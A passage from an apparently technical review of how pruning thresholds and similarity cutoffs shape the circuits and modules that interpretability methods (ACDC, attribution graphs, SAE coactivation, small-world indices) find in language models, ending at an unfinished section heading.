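Lowering ε adds the same amount to every weight, so the weights become more nearly equal. Once ε falls below about 0.007, the halves merge into a single module. A stricter tolerance therefore tends to produce fewer and larger modules, even among edges that every tolerance would keep. Changing the base of the logarithm multiplies every weight by the same number, which leaves Q unchanged.

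### Modules in toy models and in GPT-2

Bushnaq and colleagues first tested the method on small transformers trained on modular addition. Each model receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. These models tend to represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies, so each module should ideally contain the features for one frequency.

In one model, the modules mostly separated the frequencies. However, the team had picked this model because it was the simplest of five, and had tuned γ to 0.5 instead of using the default of 1. They could identify the frequencies without searching for modules, so a match after tuning γ is weaker evidence than a match at the default would have been. The modules in the other four models were less clear-cut, and the team concluded that the search did not reliably achieve its goals.

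The tolerance in these tests was an accuracy of 99.9%, and the team wrote that "other thresholds yield similar results". That remark is about how many edges a model needs when it uses their features rather than ordinary principal components. They did not report whether the modules stayed the same at other tolerances. Because of the logarithm, similar edge counts would not guarantee similar modules.

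The team also found structure by looking at the graph, without using Leiden to search for modules. In small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. A path of heavy edges separated animals from vehicles. When the team set the feature on this path to its average value for the true category, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence about what the feature does.

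The results for language models were mostly negative. In GPT-2 small, Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80 to 95% of the interactions while keeping the increase in loss below 0.1. An increase of 0.1 lowers the geometric mean probability the model gives to the correct next token by about 10%. They call this increase relatively large and the tolerance "arbitrary", since they only needed it to compare two sets of features.

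Removing 80 to 95% of the edges also leaves many in place. Two neighbouring layers with 768 features each, the width of GPT-2 small, would have about 590,000 possible edges, and 29,000 to 118,000 would remain. The team could not make much sense of the remaining graph and found no evidence of modules in the language models. They suspected their basic assumption was wrong, because a language model may represent more features than a layer has dimensions.

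### ACDC and its threshold

Researchers more often use performance to find the circuit for a single task. Like the circuits in sparse models, such a circuit need not be a module. But a similar cutoff determines which parts of the network belong to it, and researchers have studied the effects of that cutoff in more detail.

ACDC, from Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automates the search. In one of its tasks, GPT-2 small gets an unfinished sentence in which John and Mary go shopping and Mary hands some milk to someone, and it has to supply the name "John". For each prompt, the researcher prepares a corrupted version that lacks the information needed for the task. The algorithm starts at the output and works back through the model. At each edge, it replaces the signal with the one from the corrupted prompt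 and removes the edge permanently if

D(G‖H without the edge) − D(G‖H) < τ

G is the full model, H is the graph that remains so far, and D is the KL divergence, which measures how much their predictions differ. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit.

Bushnaq and colleagues limited the total damage, but τ limits only the damage from each removal, so if the algorithm removes 30,000 edges, the divergence could in principle approach 30,000τ. The outcome also depends on the order of removal. If two edges carry the same information and either is sufficient, the algorithm can remove whichever it tests first and must then keep the other. Conmy and colleagues found that the order changed the result in one of their experiments.

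On a task where GPT-2 small has to complete a year so that it is later than another, ACDC selected 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. But on the task with John and Mary, it found the heads that work against the correct answer only when τ was very small. Conmy and colleagues describe the algorithm as very sensitive to its settings and to the measure of performance. The type of replacement signal could matter more than τ. In two tiny transformers built to run known algorithms, ACDC recovered the circuit perfectly at any τ above zero when it replaced signals with zeros, but did poorly when it used signals from corrupted inputs.

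A researcher may also choose τ for convenience. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) compares several small models with τ set to 0.03 in every experiment, partly "for visualization purposes". The paper also states that a lower τ gives a sparser circuit, but the algorithm does the reverse. A fixed τ has the same weakness as an absolute cutoff in brain research. If every replacement affects one model's predictions less than another's, the first model's circuit will be smaller even if the two models are organised alike.

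### Attribution graphs and groups made by hand

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained a replacement for part of a model, made of features, only a few of which are active at once. They then built an attribution graph for a single prompt. Its nodes are mainly these features, and its edges show how strongly each one directly affects others or the output. Even a short prompt can have millions of edges.

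Their pruning keeps the nodes and edges with the most direct or indirect influence on the output. With the default settings, it removes about 90% of the nodes, and the graph explains 20% less of the behaviour. The open-source package *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* has default thresholds of 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges. These are shares of cumulative influence, so the remaining nodes account for about 80% of the total. Influence is calculated from the graph, so the thresholds do not directly guarantee that the original model would work without the discarded parts.

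A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues group related features into supernodes by hand. For a prompt that asks for the acronym of "National Digital Analytics Group", they combined three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts, because only the word's first letter mattered for this prompt. They tried clustering the graph automatically, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. The supernodes are therefore groups that researchers chose to explain one prompt, not modules found by an algorithm.

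Researchers tested these groups by changing the activity of their features. When the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path handles the last digit of the sum and another handles its approximate size. Suppressing the last-digit features of either number disrupted the last-digit path and left the other mostly intact. This supports the division into two paths but doesn't establish which path every feature belongs to.

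Other researchers have tried to automate the grouping. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* selects nodes by cumulative influence, then compares their activity on a set of related prompts. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) splits attribution graphs into supernodes by spectral clustering and searches these for a circuit. A circuit is accepted if it keeps more than 90% of the model's accuracy. That test applies to the whole circuit, so a different division of the same features into supernodes would also pass.

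*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) measured how much the pruned graph depends on the thresholds. The strictest of three threshold settings kept 625 edges, or 2.5% of the edges kept by at least one setting. Yet these edges carried about 80% of the full graph's total edge weight. A score based on total weight can therefore change little while the number of edges changes 40-fold.

Parekh also compared nine settings that were strict about nodes and loose about edges, or the reverse. The average Jaccard index, the fraction of two graphs' combined edges that appear in both, was 0.33 for the language model Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 for Llama-3.2-1B. Parekh chose these settings to prune different parts of the graph, so graphs pruned with the settings that researchers normally use may overlap more.

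### Scoring circuits of many sizes

A benchmark that compares methods at one threshold might reward a method only because the threshold suits it. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore score each method over ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges. At each size they calculate

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

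where m measures how strongly the model prefers the correct answer to the answer for an altered prompt. C is the circuit, N is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit has the same preference as the full model, and 0 means that it recovers none of it.

"MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark" plots faithfulness against circuit size and calculates two areas. CPR is the area under the curve, and a high value means that the method finds circuits that do the task well. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, and a low value means that the circuits behave like the full model. A circuit that leaves out heads working against the correct answer may favor that answer more strongly than the full model does, which raises CPR but makes CMD worse.

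Averaging over sizes makes comparisons between methods fairer, but the small circuits that people can interpret barely affect the score. Under the stated formulas, half the area comes from circuits with 50 to 100% of the edges, and less than 1% from circuits with at most 1% of them. Sizes also depend on the counting rule. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) counts including a node as including all its outgoing edges. Researchers can't use the areas to choose which size of circuit to describe.

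The size of the subgraph also depends on how performance is measured. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) estimated which subgraph of a given size best approximates a model's output. A small subgraph, mostly of nodes in early layers, could reproduce the head of the output distribution (the most likely next tokens). The subgraph could therefore probably be much smaller if the tolerance were based on the top prediction rather than on all the predicted probabilities.

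### How much circuits change with the settings

Most recent stability studies use a faster method related to ACDC that estimates each edge's effect from gradients instead of testing it. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) applied seven variants of this method to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the task with years. Six of the resulting circuits disagreed with the full model on 19 or 20% of inputs, but they ranged in size from 10 to 28. Two of the six had an overlap of less than 0.1 with the most typical circuit.

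These figures may overstate how much circuits can differ and still perform equally well. On the task with John and Mary, circuits of size 3 and 12 both disagreed with the model on 69% of inputs. Neither circuit performs the task, and any nearly empty circuit might get the same score. The same could be true, to a lesser degree, of the circuits for the task with years.

Circuits also change when the prompts vary but the settings stay fixed. Resampling the prompts gave circuits with an average Jaccard index of 0.56 across models and tasks. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. They add that some of the instability could come from too few prompts or errors in estimating each edge's effect, so it doesn't prove that a model has several equally good circuits.

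Some evidence supports that second explanation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compares circuits from four separate samples of 1,000 prompts each. A modified scoring method, CEAP, made the circuits more alike without making them less faithful, so at least part of the instability came from the older method. *Certified Circuits* (2026), which studies image classifiers, keeps a component only if it appears often enough over many random deletions from the data, and otherwise leaves it undecided. The resulting circuits were highly stable across random seeds, but this approach needs its own threshold for how often a component must appear.

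*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied seven settings at once for GPT-2 small on the task with John and Mary. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 gave a circuit that met the performance threshold. The median overlap between two circuits was 4% of their combined edges, so two circuits of the median size, 200 edges, would share about 15.

Mahale summarized each circuit by where in the model its computation happens and how many components are involved. Two randomly chosen combinations of settings gave different summaries 73% of the time. The rate was 71% when both combinations used the same performance threshold and 59% when they used the same measure of performance. It fell to 27% when only circuits of equal size were compared, while the rate for random circuits of equal size was 42%.

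Circuit size mattered so much partly because it was linked to location. Of the circuits with the most components, 84% lay mainly in early layers, while 74% of those with the fewest lay mainly in late layers. A claim that GPT-2 does this task in its late layers may therefore reflect the size at which the search stopped. Fixing the threshold probably helped little because it explained only about 4% of the variation in circuit size. The combination of two other settings, how the prompts were corrupted and how the removed signals were replaced, explained about 79%.

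Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) are less pessimistic in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five language models, using tokens of different frequencies. Each circuit copies a token from earlier in a sequence. The circuits had different edges, even when they repeated the extraction with tokens of the same frequency. But edges found only for rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The tests could miss differences in accuracy smaller than about one to three percentage points.

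In Mahale's data, by contrast, two circuits got the same examples right hardly more often than expected by chance. The two studies used different tasks and search methods, but their performance requirements may also explain some of the disagreement. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten edges, and the smallest circuits were right about half the time. Many qualified on comprehensiveness, which usually measures how much performance drops when the circuit is removed. A few edges can be necessary for a task without being able to perform it alone, and there is no reason to expect such fragments to be interchangeable.

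How researchers run a circuit also affects whether it passes. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any node that starts at least one edge in the circuit. This restores edges that the cutoff removed, which makes any tolerance easier to meet. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this practice could raise apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

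### Why equal performance allows different modules

Suppose a model passes the same information from feature A to feature D through both B and C, and either route is enough. Removing either one alone doesn't reduce accuracy, so the graph without B and the graph without C both pass a performance test. A search for modules would then group A and D with C in the first graph and with B in the second, though all four might belong together in the full graph. Large models often have such backup routes.

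Even if every edge had a clear rank, several cutoffs could satisfy the same tolerance. For example, the eight-node graph might describe a model whose accuracy is 100% when it keeps all its edges, 99.95% when it keeps the twelve edges inside the halves, and 99.92% when it keeps only the four inside the pairs. All three graphs meet a tolerance of 99.9%, but after binarising, their best partitions are one module, two halves and four pairs, respectively. A rule that removes as many edges as the tolerance allows would choose the four pairs.

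The performance test also comes before the search for modules, and assigning features to modules doesn't change the model. The ablated model would have the same accuracy whether Leiden returned two modules or ten. Keeping 99.9% of accuracy is therefore evidence that the removed edges were unnecessary for the task, at least when removed together, but not evidence for any particular grouping of the remaining features. To test the grouping, a researcher could ablate only the edges between modules and compare the loss in performance with that from ablating equally strong edges within modules.

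## Groups of features that fire together

Most recent attempts to find modules in language models start from features already extracted with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of many features, only a few of them active at once. SAE features are usually easier to interpret than neurons, but each layer has thousands of them, and one concept can have features in many layers. Researchers can gather a concept's features by grouping those that fire on the same text, which takes less compute than ablating every edge. They still have to decide how closely two features' activity must match before connecting them with an edge.

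### Modules from a single prompt

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, built such groups for Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, using 16,384 SAE features per layer. They gave the model short prompts containing three examples and a question, such as the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia followed by "The capital city of China is". In each layer, they selected the five most active features at every token. They then correlated each selected feature's activity across the prompt's tokens with that of every selected feature in the next layer, and drew an edge between two features if their correlation exceeded 0.9.

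Next they removed every feature active on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text, because such features respond in many unrelated contexts. They treated each connected component of the remaining graph as a candidate module, so two features belonged together if any path of edges linked them. They did not search for a partition with a high modularity score.

Deng and colleagues ablated each component and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Usually only two or three components had a large effect. When they ablated one component on the question about China's capital, the top prediction changed from Beijing, at 97%, to Madrid, at 39%, followed by Warsaw and Rome. They interpreted this component as representing China.

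They made these choices by hand. In tasks other than country facts, no single component worked well enough, so they merged several. For countries and translations, they then kept only the features that recurred across prompts about the same concept or relation. Published descriptions of the features helped little. For example, no component from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain.

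### Steering with the components

Deng and colleagues tested the components mainly by steering the model. They ablated the component for the concept in a question and amplified the component for another concept. When they replaced China with Nigeria, the model answered a question about China's language with "English". They could also change the relation, for example from capital to currency, or change both the country and relation. The questions used different wording from the prompts that produced the components. The table gives the average success rates.

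| Task | Change the concept | Change the relation | Change both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about 10 countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translations of 11 words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transformations of 8 verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The country results also held in the larger Gemma 2 9B, at 93%, 97% and 92%. They are somewhat optimistic, because Deng and colleagues chose the amplification strength that gave the highest success rate. Changing the country worked 96% of the time at a strength of 0.1 but only 54% at 0.2.

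The average for verb relations combines very different results. Steering towards the first letter of a verb worked 81% of the time and towards its capitalised form 31%, but steering towards a synonym, an antonym or the past tense never worked. Deng and colleagues suggest that attention heads handle such relations better than a specialised group of features could. Another possible explanation is the 1% limit, since past-tense verbs are common in English and a general past-tense feature could exceed the limit and be removed before the search. Preliminary experiments showed that ablating frequently active features makes the model's output incoherent, so the limit does exclude features that the model needs. An earlier version of the study, *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, focused on countries, where the method works best.

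Deng and colleagues report results for 20 steering strengths, but for SAE features they report only one correlation cutoff and one frequency limit. An appendix on transcoders, whose features imitate a layer's computation instead of describing its activity, comes closest to testing these settings. After trying progressively lower cutoffs, they settled on 0.7 and dropped the 1% frequency limit. The components became very large, and those for different languages overlapped considerably. They then kept only the features unique to each language, and steering worked about 27% of the time. The type of feature, the cutoff and the limit all changed at once, so the appendix can't show how much each contributed.

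### How one edge can join two groups

Connected components are unusually sensitive to the cutoff because a single edge can merge two of them. Lowering the cutoff step by step produces the same groups as single-linkage clustering, which repeatedly merges the two clusters with the strongest single edge between them. The method's well-known weakness is chaining, in which a series of close neighbours links items that have little in common.

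In the eight-node graph from the first section, a cutoff of 0.3 separates the two halves. Suppose noise raises one of the sixteen edges between them from 0.2 to 0.35. All eight nodes now form one connected component. A search for the highest modularity score would still return the two halves, with a score of 0.42, because twelve of the thirteen remaining edges lie inside them.

Components can also grow suddenly. In a very large random graph with an average of c edges per node, the share S of nodes in the largest component satisfies

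S = 1 − e^(−cS)

In a large random graph where each node has c edges on average, the largest connected group contains practically none of the nodes while c is below 1. Its share rises to 58% at c = 1.5 and 80% at c = 2. A small change in the pruning threshold when c is near 1 can therefore turn many small modules into one large one.

Chaining is a particular risk in the graphs of Deng and colleagues because edges join only adjacent layers, so features in distant layers can be in the same component only through a chain. If each edge in the chain has a correlation of 0.9, the lower limit given earlier means the correlation between its ends can be as low as 0.22 after three edges and negative after four. The component for China spans nearly all the layers, so the cutoff alone doesn't guarantee that its first and last features fire together.

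Removing accidental edges reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. *preliminary results on building graphs from saes*, a LessWrong post, covers one layer of the larger Gemma 2 27B. Its method predicts each feature's activity from that of a few others, in 30 samples of text and in shuffled versions of each. In the real samples, 204,609 edges appeared at least once, but the shuffled data gave 196,273, so about 96% of the edges could be due to chance. Requiring an edge to appear in two samples left 57,047 edges, of which only about 3.5% should be accidental.

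The strictest rule kept only the 302 edges that appeared in all 30 samples. Even then, one connected component contained 98 of the 227 remaining features. Several small components had clear grammatical themes, such as possessive pronouns, but the groups inside the large one were less coherent. *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*, which describes a very similar method, reports that raw correlations do not explain its graphs well. A graph built from correlations may therefore produce different groups.

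### A perfect correlation from one token

A correlation above 0.9 can be a weak requirement on the country prompts, which have only about 30 tokens and name the country once. Suppose two features are active only on the country token. Each series of activations then has one positive number and zeros elsewhere, so one series is a multiple of the other. Their correlation is exactly 1, regardless of how strongly the features activate or what they mean.

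For example, the word "China" might activate one feature for the country and another for porcelain. If neither is active elsewhere in the prompt, their correlation is 1, so they are joined by an edge that even a cutoff of 0.99 would not remove. If all five selected features in each of two neighbouring layers are active only on this token, all 25 cross-layer pairs have a correlation of 1 and the ten features form one component.

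The correlation cutoff of 0.9 does exclude some pairs. If two features are both active on one token and one of them is also active on a second, their correlation over a 30-token prompt exceeds 0.9 only if that second activation is less than about half as strong as the first. The cutoff therefore tests whether two features are active on the same tokens, but when the word occurs only once, passing it is weak evidence that their meanings are related.

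Deng and colleagues found that the main China components from the capital and currency prompts were identical. This shows that the procedure is repeatable, but an unrelated feature that fires on the word "China", such as one for porcelain, would probably appear in both prompts too. Their components for relations have better support, because the words that name the relation occur four times in each prompt, and keeping only features that recur across countries removes those tied to a single country. For concepts, a better check would be to calculate the correlations over many varied sentences, where features for the country and for porcelain would often fire separately.

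### Communities across layers

Two studies from 2024 used much more text. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) compared features in adjacent layers of GPT-2 small over 10 million tokens. They warn that a correlation between two features may be spurious if they fire together fewer than about ten times. Even with this much text, 86% of the feature pairs between two of the middle layers fired together ten times or fewer, because SAE features are so rarely active.

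Balcells and colleagues used four measures of similarity between features: ordinary correlation, Jaccard similarity, sufficiency and necessity. Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens on which both features fire divided by the number on which at least one fires. Sufficiency is the share of the earlier feature's firings on which the later one also fires, and necessity is the share of the later feature's firings on which the earlier one also fires. The researchers set every value below 0.1 to zero, because such pairs were unlikely to be strongly connected, and searched for modules with the Louvain and Leiden algorithms.

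A cutoff of 0.1 means something different for each measure. Suppose an earlier feature fires on 1,000 tokens, and a later, more specialised one fires on 100 of the same tokens and no others. Necessity is 1, while sufficiency and Jaccard similarity are both 0.1. If the features were either on or off, their correlation would be about 0.32. If the earlier feature fired on one more token, the edge would disappear under sufficiency and Jaccard similarity but keep its full weight under necessity. The choice of measure therefore affects whether general and specialised features end up in the same module. In one community found with necessity, an early feature responds to "evidence" in several contexts and a later one mainly to evidence in court.

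Many of the communities had a clear theme, such as the programming language C++, but one contained features for two unrelated names, Allen and Adams. This merger could be due to the resolution limit of the modularity score or to an edge that a higher cutoff would have removed.

Balcells and colleagues varied the similarity measure and the algorithm, but their published examples all use a cutoff of 0.1, and they did not measure how much the communities' membership changed. They were more careful in choosing a separate cutoff for deciding when a feature has passed unchanged into the next layer. An experimenter looked at random pairs of features with similar correlations, judged whether their machine-written descriptions meant the same thing, and adjusted the cutoff accordingly, arriving at about 0.95. This at least ties the cutoff to a judgement about meaning, although some of the descriptions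 were wrong.

Ablating individual features also showed that more similar pairs tended to have stronger causal effects. This supports using similarity as an edge weight, but it doesn't test the boundaries between communities.

### Feature families

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for groups of features within one SAE. They trained SAEs on embeddings of about 425,000 astronomy and computer science abstracts. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. They weighted each edge between two features by the share of one feature's activations in which the other was also active, and removed edges with weights below a threshold τ of 0.1.

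They built a maximum spanning tree from the remaining edges, connecting the features through the strongest possible edges without forming loops. They pointed each edge from the more frequently active feature to the less frequent one. A feature family consists of a general "parent" feature and all the features reachable from it. They then removed the parents and repeated the process, for three rounds in total, and discarded near-duplicate families.

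The families still depend on τ, though the tree makes this harder to see. If the weights are symmetric, raising τ only deletes the tree's weakest edges, and the remaining pieces are the connected components of the graph after the same cutoff. The first round of families therefore has the same weakness as single linkage, since one edge just above 0.1 can place a whole family underneath another. Later rounds may reveal some of the smaller families inside.

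O'Neill and colleagues varied the subject area and the SAE, but kept τ, the number of rounds and the rule for duplicates fixed. Families were less distinct in larger SAEs. In astronomy, features co-occurred 5.1 times as much within families as between them in the smallest SAE, but only twice as much in the largest. In computer science, the ratio fell from 8.4 to 1.8. Clarke likewise reports in *SAE Latent Co-occurrence* that clusters of co-occurring features become smaller and rarer as SAEs grow. But O'Neill and colleagues' larger SAEs also allowed more features to be active at once, so SAE size may not be the only cause. Whatever the cause, a τ of 0.1 may not be equally strict for SAEs of different sizes.

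*Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) keeps the strongest neighbours of each feature instead of applying a fixed threshold. This prevents features with weaker connections from losing all their edges, but it can also keep an accidental edge when a feature has no stronger ones.

### Testing changes in graph construction

Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, tested their groups under different construction settings. They drew a separate graph for each of 2,048 features from one layer of GPT-2 small. The nodes are the 30 tokens that appear most often near the feature's strong activations, and two tokens share an edge if they occur together at least three times. They then sorted the features into ten clusters by the structure of their graphs. The cutoff for drawing an edge therefore changes the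 graph inside each feature, and only indirectly affects which features are grouped together.

They tried 12 combinations of settings, with windows of 5, 10 or 15 tokens, 30 or 50 nodes, and a minimum of three or five joint occurrences. They kept the language model, the layer, the set of features and the number of clusters fixed. They planned to compare the resulting clusters with the adjusted Rand index, but reported only purity for these 12 combinations, which ranged from 0.655 to 0.812. Purity is the share of features whose type, such as mainly letters or mainly punctuation, matches the most common type in their cluster. They concluded that the structure did not depend on a single setting, although cluster boundaries shifted modestly.

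Purity can't support that conclusion, because it can stay nearly the same while the clusters change almost completely. When Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues deleted every edge from the graphs, average purity only fell from 0.757 to 0.754, but the adjusted Rand index between the old and new clusters was just 0.088. Replacing the graphs with directed versions also gave a purity of 0.754, with an index of 0.123.

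The purity score of 0.754 would repeat if punctuation and other symbols were the most common type in every cluster, because purity would then equal the overall share of such features, however the features were divided. Putting all 2,048 features into one cluster would also score 0.754. If each feature's type were fixed, purity couldn't fall below that share, so the lowest score of 0.655 suggests that the settings also changed which type some features received. The range of scores across the 12 combinations therefore can't show how much the clusters changed.

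A check with Python code gave a much higher adjusted Rand index, 0.944, but it was an easy test. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues used the code only to decide which features to keep, which left 2,030 of the original 2,048. They then clustered those features using the similarities from the original text. A better test would be to rebuild the graphs from the code and report the index for each of the 12 combinations.

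### Whether successful steering vindicates a group

The cutoff arguably matters little if steering works. Deng and colleagues changed the model's answers in predictable ways by steering their components, so those components clearly contain features that affect the answers. This is much stronger evidence than a coherent set of descriptions, and it would still be good evidence if they had chosen the cutoff arbitrarily.

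But a group can pass this test even if it includes or leaves out the wrong features. For country facts, Deng and colleagues repeated the steering with only the most influential feature from each component. It worked 83% of the time for concepts (96% with full components), 83% for relations (93%) and 75% for both together (90%). The other features help, but any group that contained the most influential one might have done fairly well. The comparison may understate what one feature can do, because Deng and colleagues do not report tuning the steering strength separately for it. In O'Neill and colleagues' literature searches, steering with whole families was about as accurate as steering with single features.

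Before steering, Deng and colleagues often merged the components that the cutoff had produced or reduced them to their shared features. Merging may have compensated for a cutoff that split a concept, and keeping only shared features may have removed features that were included by accident. Both steps are reasonable ways to build a useful group, but they make the success rate less informative about the 0.9 cutoff.

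Deng and colleagues also tested whether ablating a component harms unrelated tasks. Ablating the country components left accuracy at 100% on verbs and 93% on translation. This rules out many extra members that those tasks depend on, but a component could still include features that don't affect them. Ablating a feature has no effect on a prompt where it is inactive, and the 1% limit ensures that most features are inactive on most prompts. The porcelain feature could therefore belong to the China component without affecting any of these results. The verb components were less specific, and ablating them reduced accuracy on country facts to 73%.

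Testing whether a group is both necessary and sufficient, as Shilov and colleagues do for groups of neurons, would reveal more about missing members, but a group with unnecessary members could still pass. One could test the boundary directly by extracting components at several cutoffs, such as 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, and steering separately with the features that enter or leave as the cutoff changes. If those features had no more effect than random features active on the same tokens, the cutoff would be drawing a boundary that makes no difference to the model's answers.

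## Language models mapped like brains

Some researchers apply the brain-imaging procedure to language models almost unchanged, with attention heads or weight matrices in place of brain regions. They also follow brain researchers in fixing a density or pruning ratio in advance. Brain researchers adopted density cutoffs partly because their scans are short and noisy, but measurements of a language model aren't limited in the same way.

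### From head activity to a graph

In *Looking Inside LLMs*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked whether the graph of a model's attention heads is related to how well the model reasons. They gave each model 400 questions from DRE-Bench, a test of working out hidden rules. For each head, they recorded the query, a vector that determines what the head looks for in the text, and averaged it over the answer's tokens to get one vector per question.

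A brain region usually has one number per image, so two regions can be compared with an ordinary correlation. To compare vectors, Huang and colleagues used canonical correlation analysis. It finds the weighted mixture of one head's numbers that correlates most strongly with some mixture of the other's, then the next best pair of mixtures, and so on. They first reduced each head's activity to the directions that account for 99% of its variance. The edge weight between heads i and j is

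S_ij = Σ atanh(ρ_q)

where ρ_q is the q-th of these correlations, and atanh is a function that rises steeply as ρ approaches 1. Because the weight is a sum, it also depends on the number of directions, as Huang and colleagues point out. Twenty correlations of 0.9 give a weight of 29, while a hundred correlations of 0.4 give 42. A cutoff on this weight can therefore favour heads whose activity is spread over many directions, even if they match other heads less closely.

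### The small-world index and reasoning

Huang and colleagues kept the strongest 25% of edges and computed the small-world index of the resulting graph:

SWI = (C / C_rand) × (E / E_rand)

C is the average clustering coefficient and E is the global efficiency. The other two terms are the same measures in randomised graphs where every head keeps its original number of edges. An index above 1 means the graph combines clustering and short routes better than its randomised versions.

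They compared the index with the model's loss on the correct answers. Level 1 questions involve rules about objects' attributes, and Level 2 questions involve spatial rules. The head counts come from the models' published designs.

| Model | Heads | Loss, Level 1 | Index, Level 1 | Loss, Level 2 | Index, Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 1,600 | 0.082 | 1.82 | 0.241 | 1.70 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1,152 | 0.095 | 1.59 | 0.281 | 1.60 |
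| Llama 3 8B | 1,024 | 0.098 | 1.38 | 0.299 | 1.59 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1,152 | 0.114 | 1.22 | 0.340 | 1.27 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 672 | 0.138 | 1.19 | 0.341 | 1.21 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 512 | 0.169 | 0.92 | 0.580 | 0.93 |

The order is the same in every column of results. A similar pattern appeared in seven training checkpoints of another model, Pythia-6.9B. Between the first and last checkpoints, its Level 2 loss fell from 0.83 to 0.37 and its index rose from 0.46 to 1.19.

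This regularity is striking, but it is weak evidence that small-world organisation is related to reasoning in particular. The six models are also in order of size, so any property that grows with size would show the same pattern. The Pythia checkpoints are all the same size, but many properties change steadily during training. The index is also noisy. On Level 1, its standard deviation over three random seeds ranged from 0.19 to 0.49, mostly larger than the gap between one model and the next.

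Huang and colleagues took the idea from research on people, including a 2012 study that linked small-world brain networks to intelligence. Langer, Pedroni and Jäncke returned to data from that line of work, electrical recordings from 74 students, in *The Problem of Thresholding in Small-World Network Analysis* (2013). They compared a high-scoring and a low-scoring group using a common method that treats the graph at each cutoff as a separate measurement. With the same participants, the difference in clustering was not significant at 10 cutoffs (p = 0.078) but became significant at 15 (p = 0.004) and more so at 35 (p = 0.00003). A sounder test, which compared the real groups with shuffled ones at each cutoff, still showed a difference.

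Larger samples have not supported the link. In *Investigating robust associations between functional connectivity based on graph theory*, Metzen, Stammen and colleagues (2024) analysed four datasets with more than 2,000 people in total. Intelligence was not associated with global efficiency or a related small-world measure in any dataset, and it was associated with clustering in only two. The finding in language models could still be right, but the human research that inspired it offers little support.

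### One density for different models

In an appendix, Huang and colleagues give the density as 25% and say that a sweep over densities identified it as "a consistent setting for comparing SWI across model families". They do not report the index at the other densities they tried. If "consistent" means that the models fell into the clearest order at 25%, the choice of density helped to produce the neat ordering in the table. The Pythia results would be less affected if those checkpoints were not used to choose the density.

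The number of heads alone does not seem to explain why larger models score higher, since Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B have the same number of heads and quite different scores. *Network ‘Small-World-Ness’* (Humphries and Gurney, 2008) reports that a similar index grew almost in proportion to the number of nodes across 27 real networks. Those networks had roughly five edges per node whatever their size, so the larger ones were sparser and C_rand shrank along with their density. Here the density is fixed at 25%, which gives larger models more edges per head (about 400 in Qwen3 14B compared with 128 in Llama 3.2 1B) and keeps C_rand near 0.25 if edges are spread evenly over the heads.

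Differences in how similarity is distributed are harder to dismiss. Suppose one large model's heads form three equal groups and another's form ten. In both models, every edge inside a group is stronger than every edge between groups, and the strengths are otherwise random. The index can then be calculated for any density.

| Density | Index with three groups | Index with ten groups |
|---|---|---|
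| 15% | 1.26 | 3.25 |
| 25% | 1.40 | 1.33 |
| 35% | 2.60 | 1.08 |

At 15%, the model with ten groups has a much higher index than the model with three, but at 35% it has a lower one. The index is highest when the cutoff keeps nearly all the edges inside groups and just enough between them to connect the graph. That density is slightly above 10% with ten groups and slightly above 33% with three. A single density therefore suits some models better than others, and an index of 1.4 against 1.33 would be weak evidence of which model is more organised. Real heads won't form such tidy groups, but a table of the index at several densities would show whether the ranking of the six models depends on the choice of 25%.

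The density also limits what the index can measure. At 25%, three-quarters of pairs have no direct edge and are at least two steps apart, so global efficiency can't exceed 0.625. A random graph of several hundred nodes comes very close to that limit. Unless some heads have very few edges, an index well above 1 at this density reflects clustering, not unusually short routes.

### Core and bridge scores

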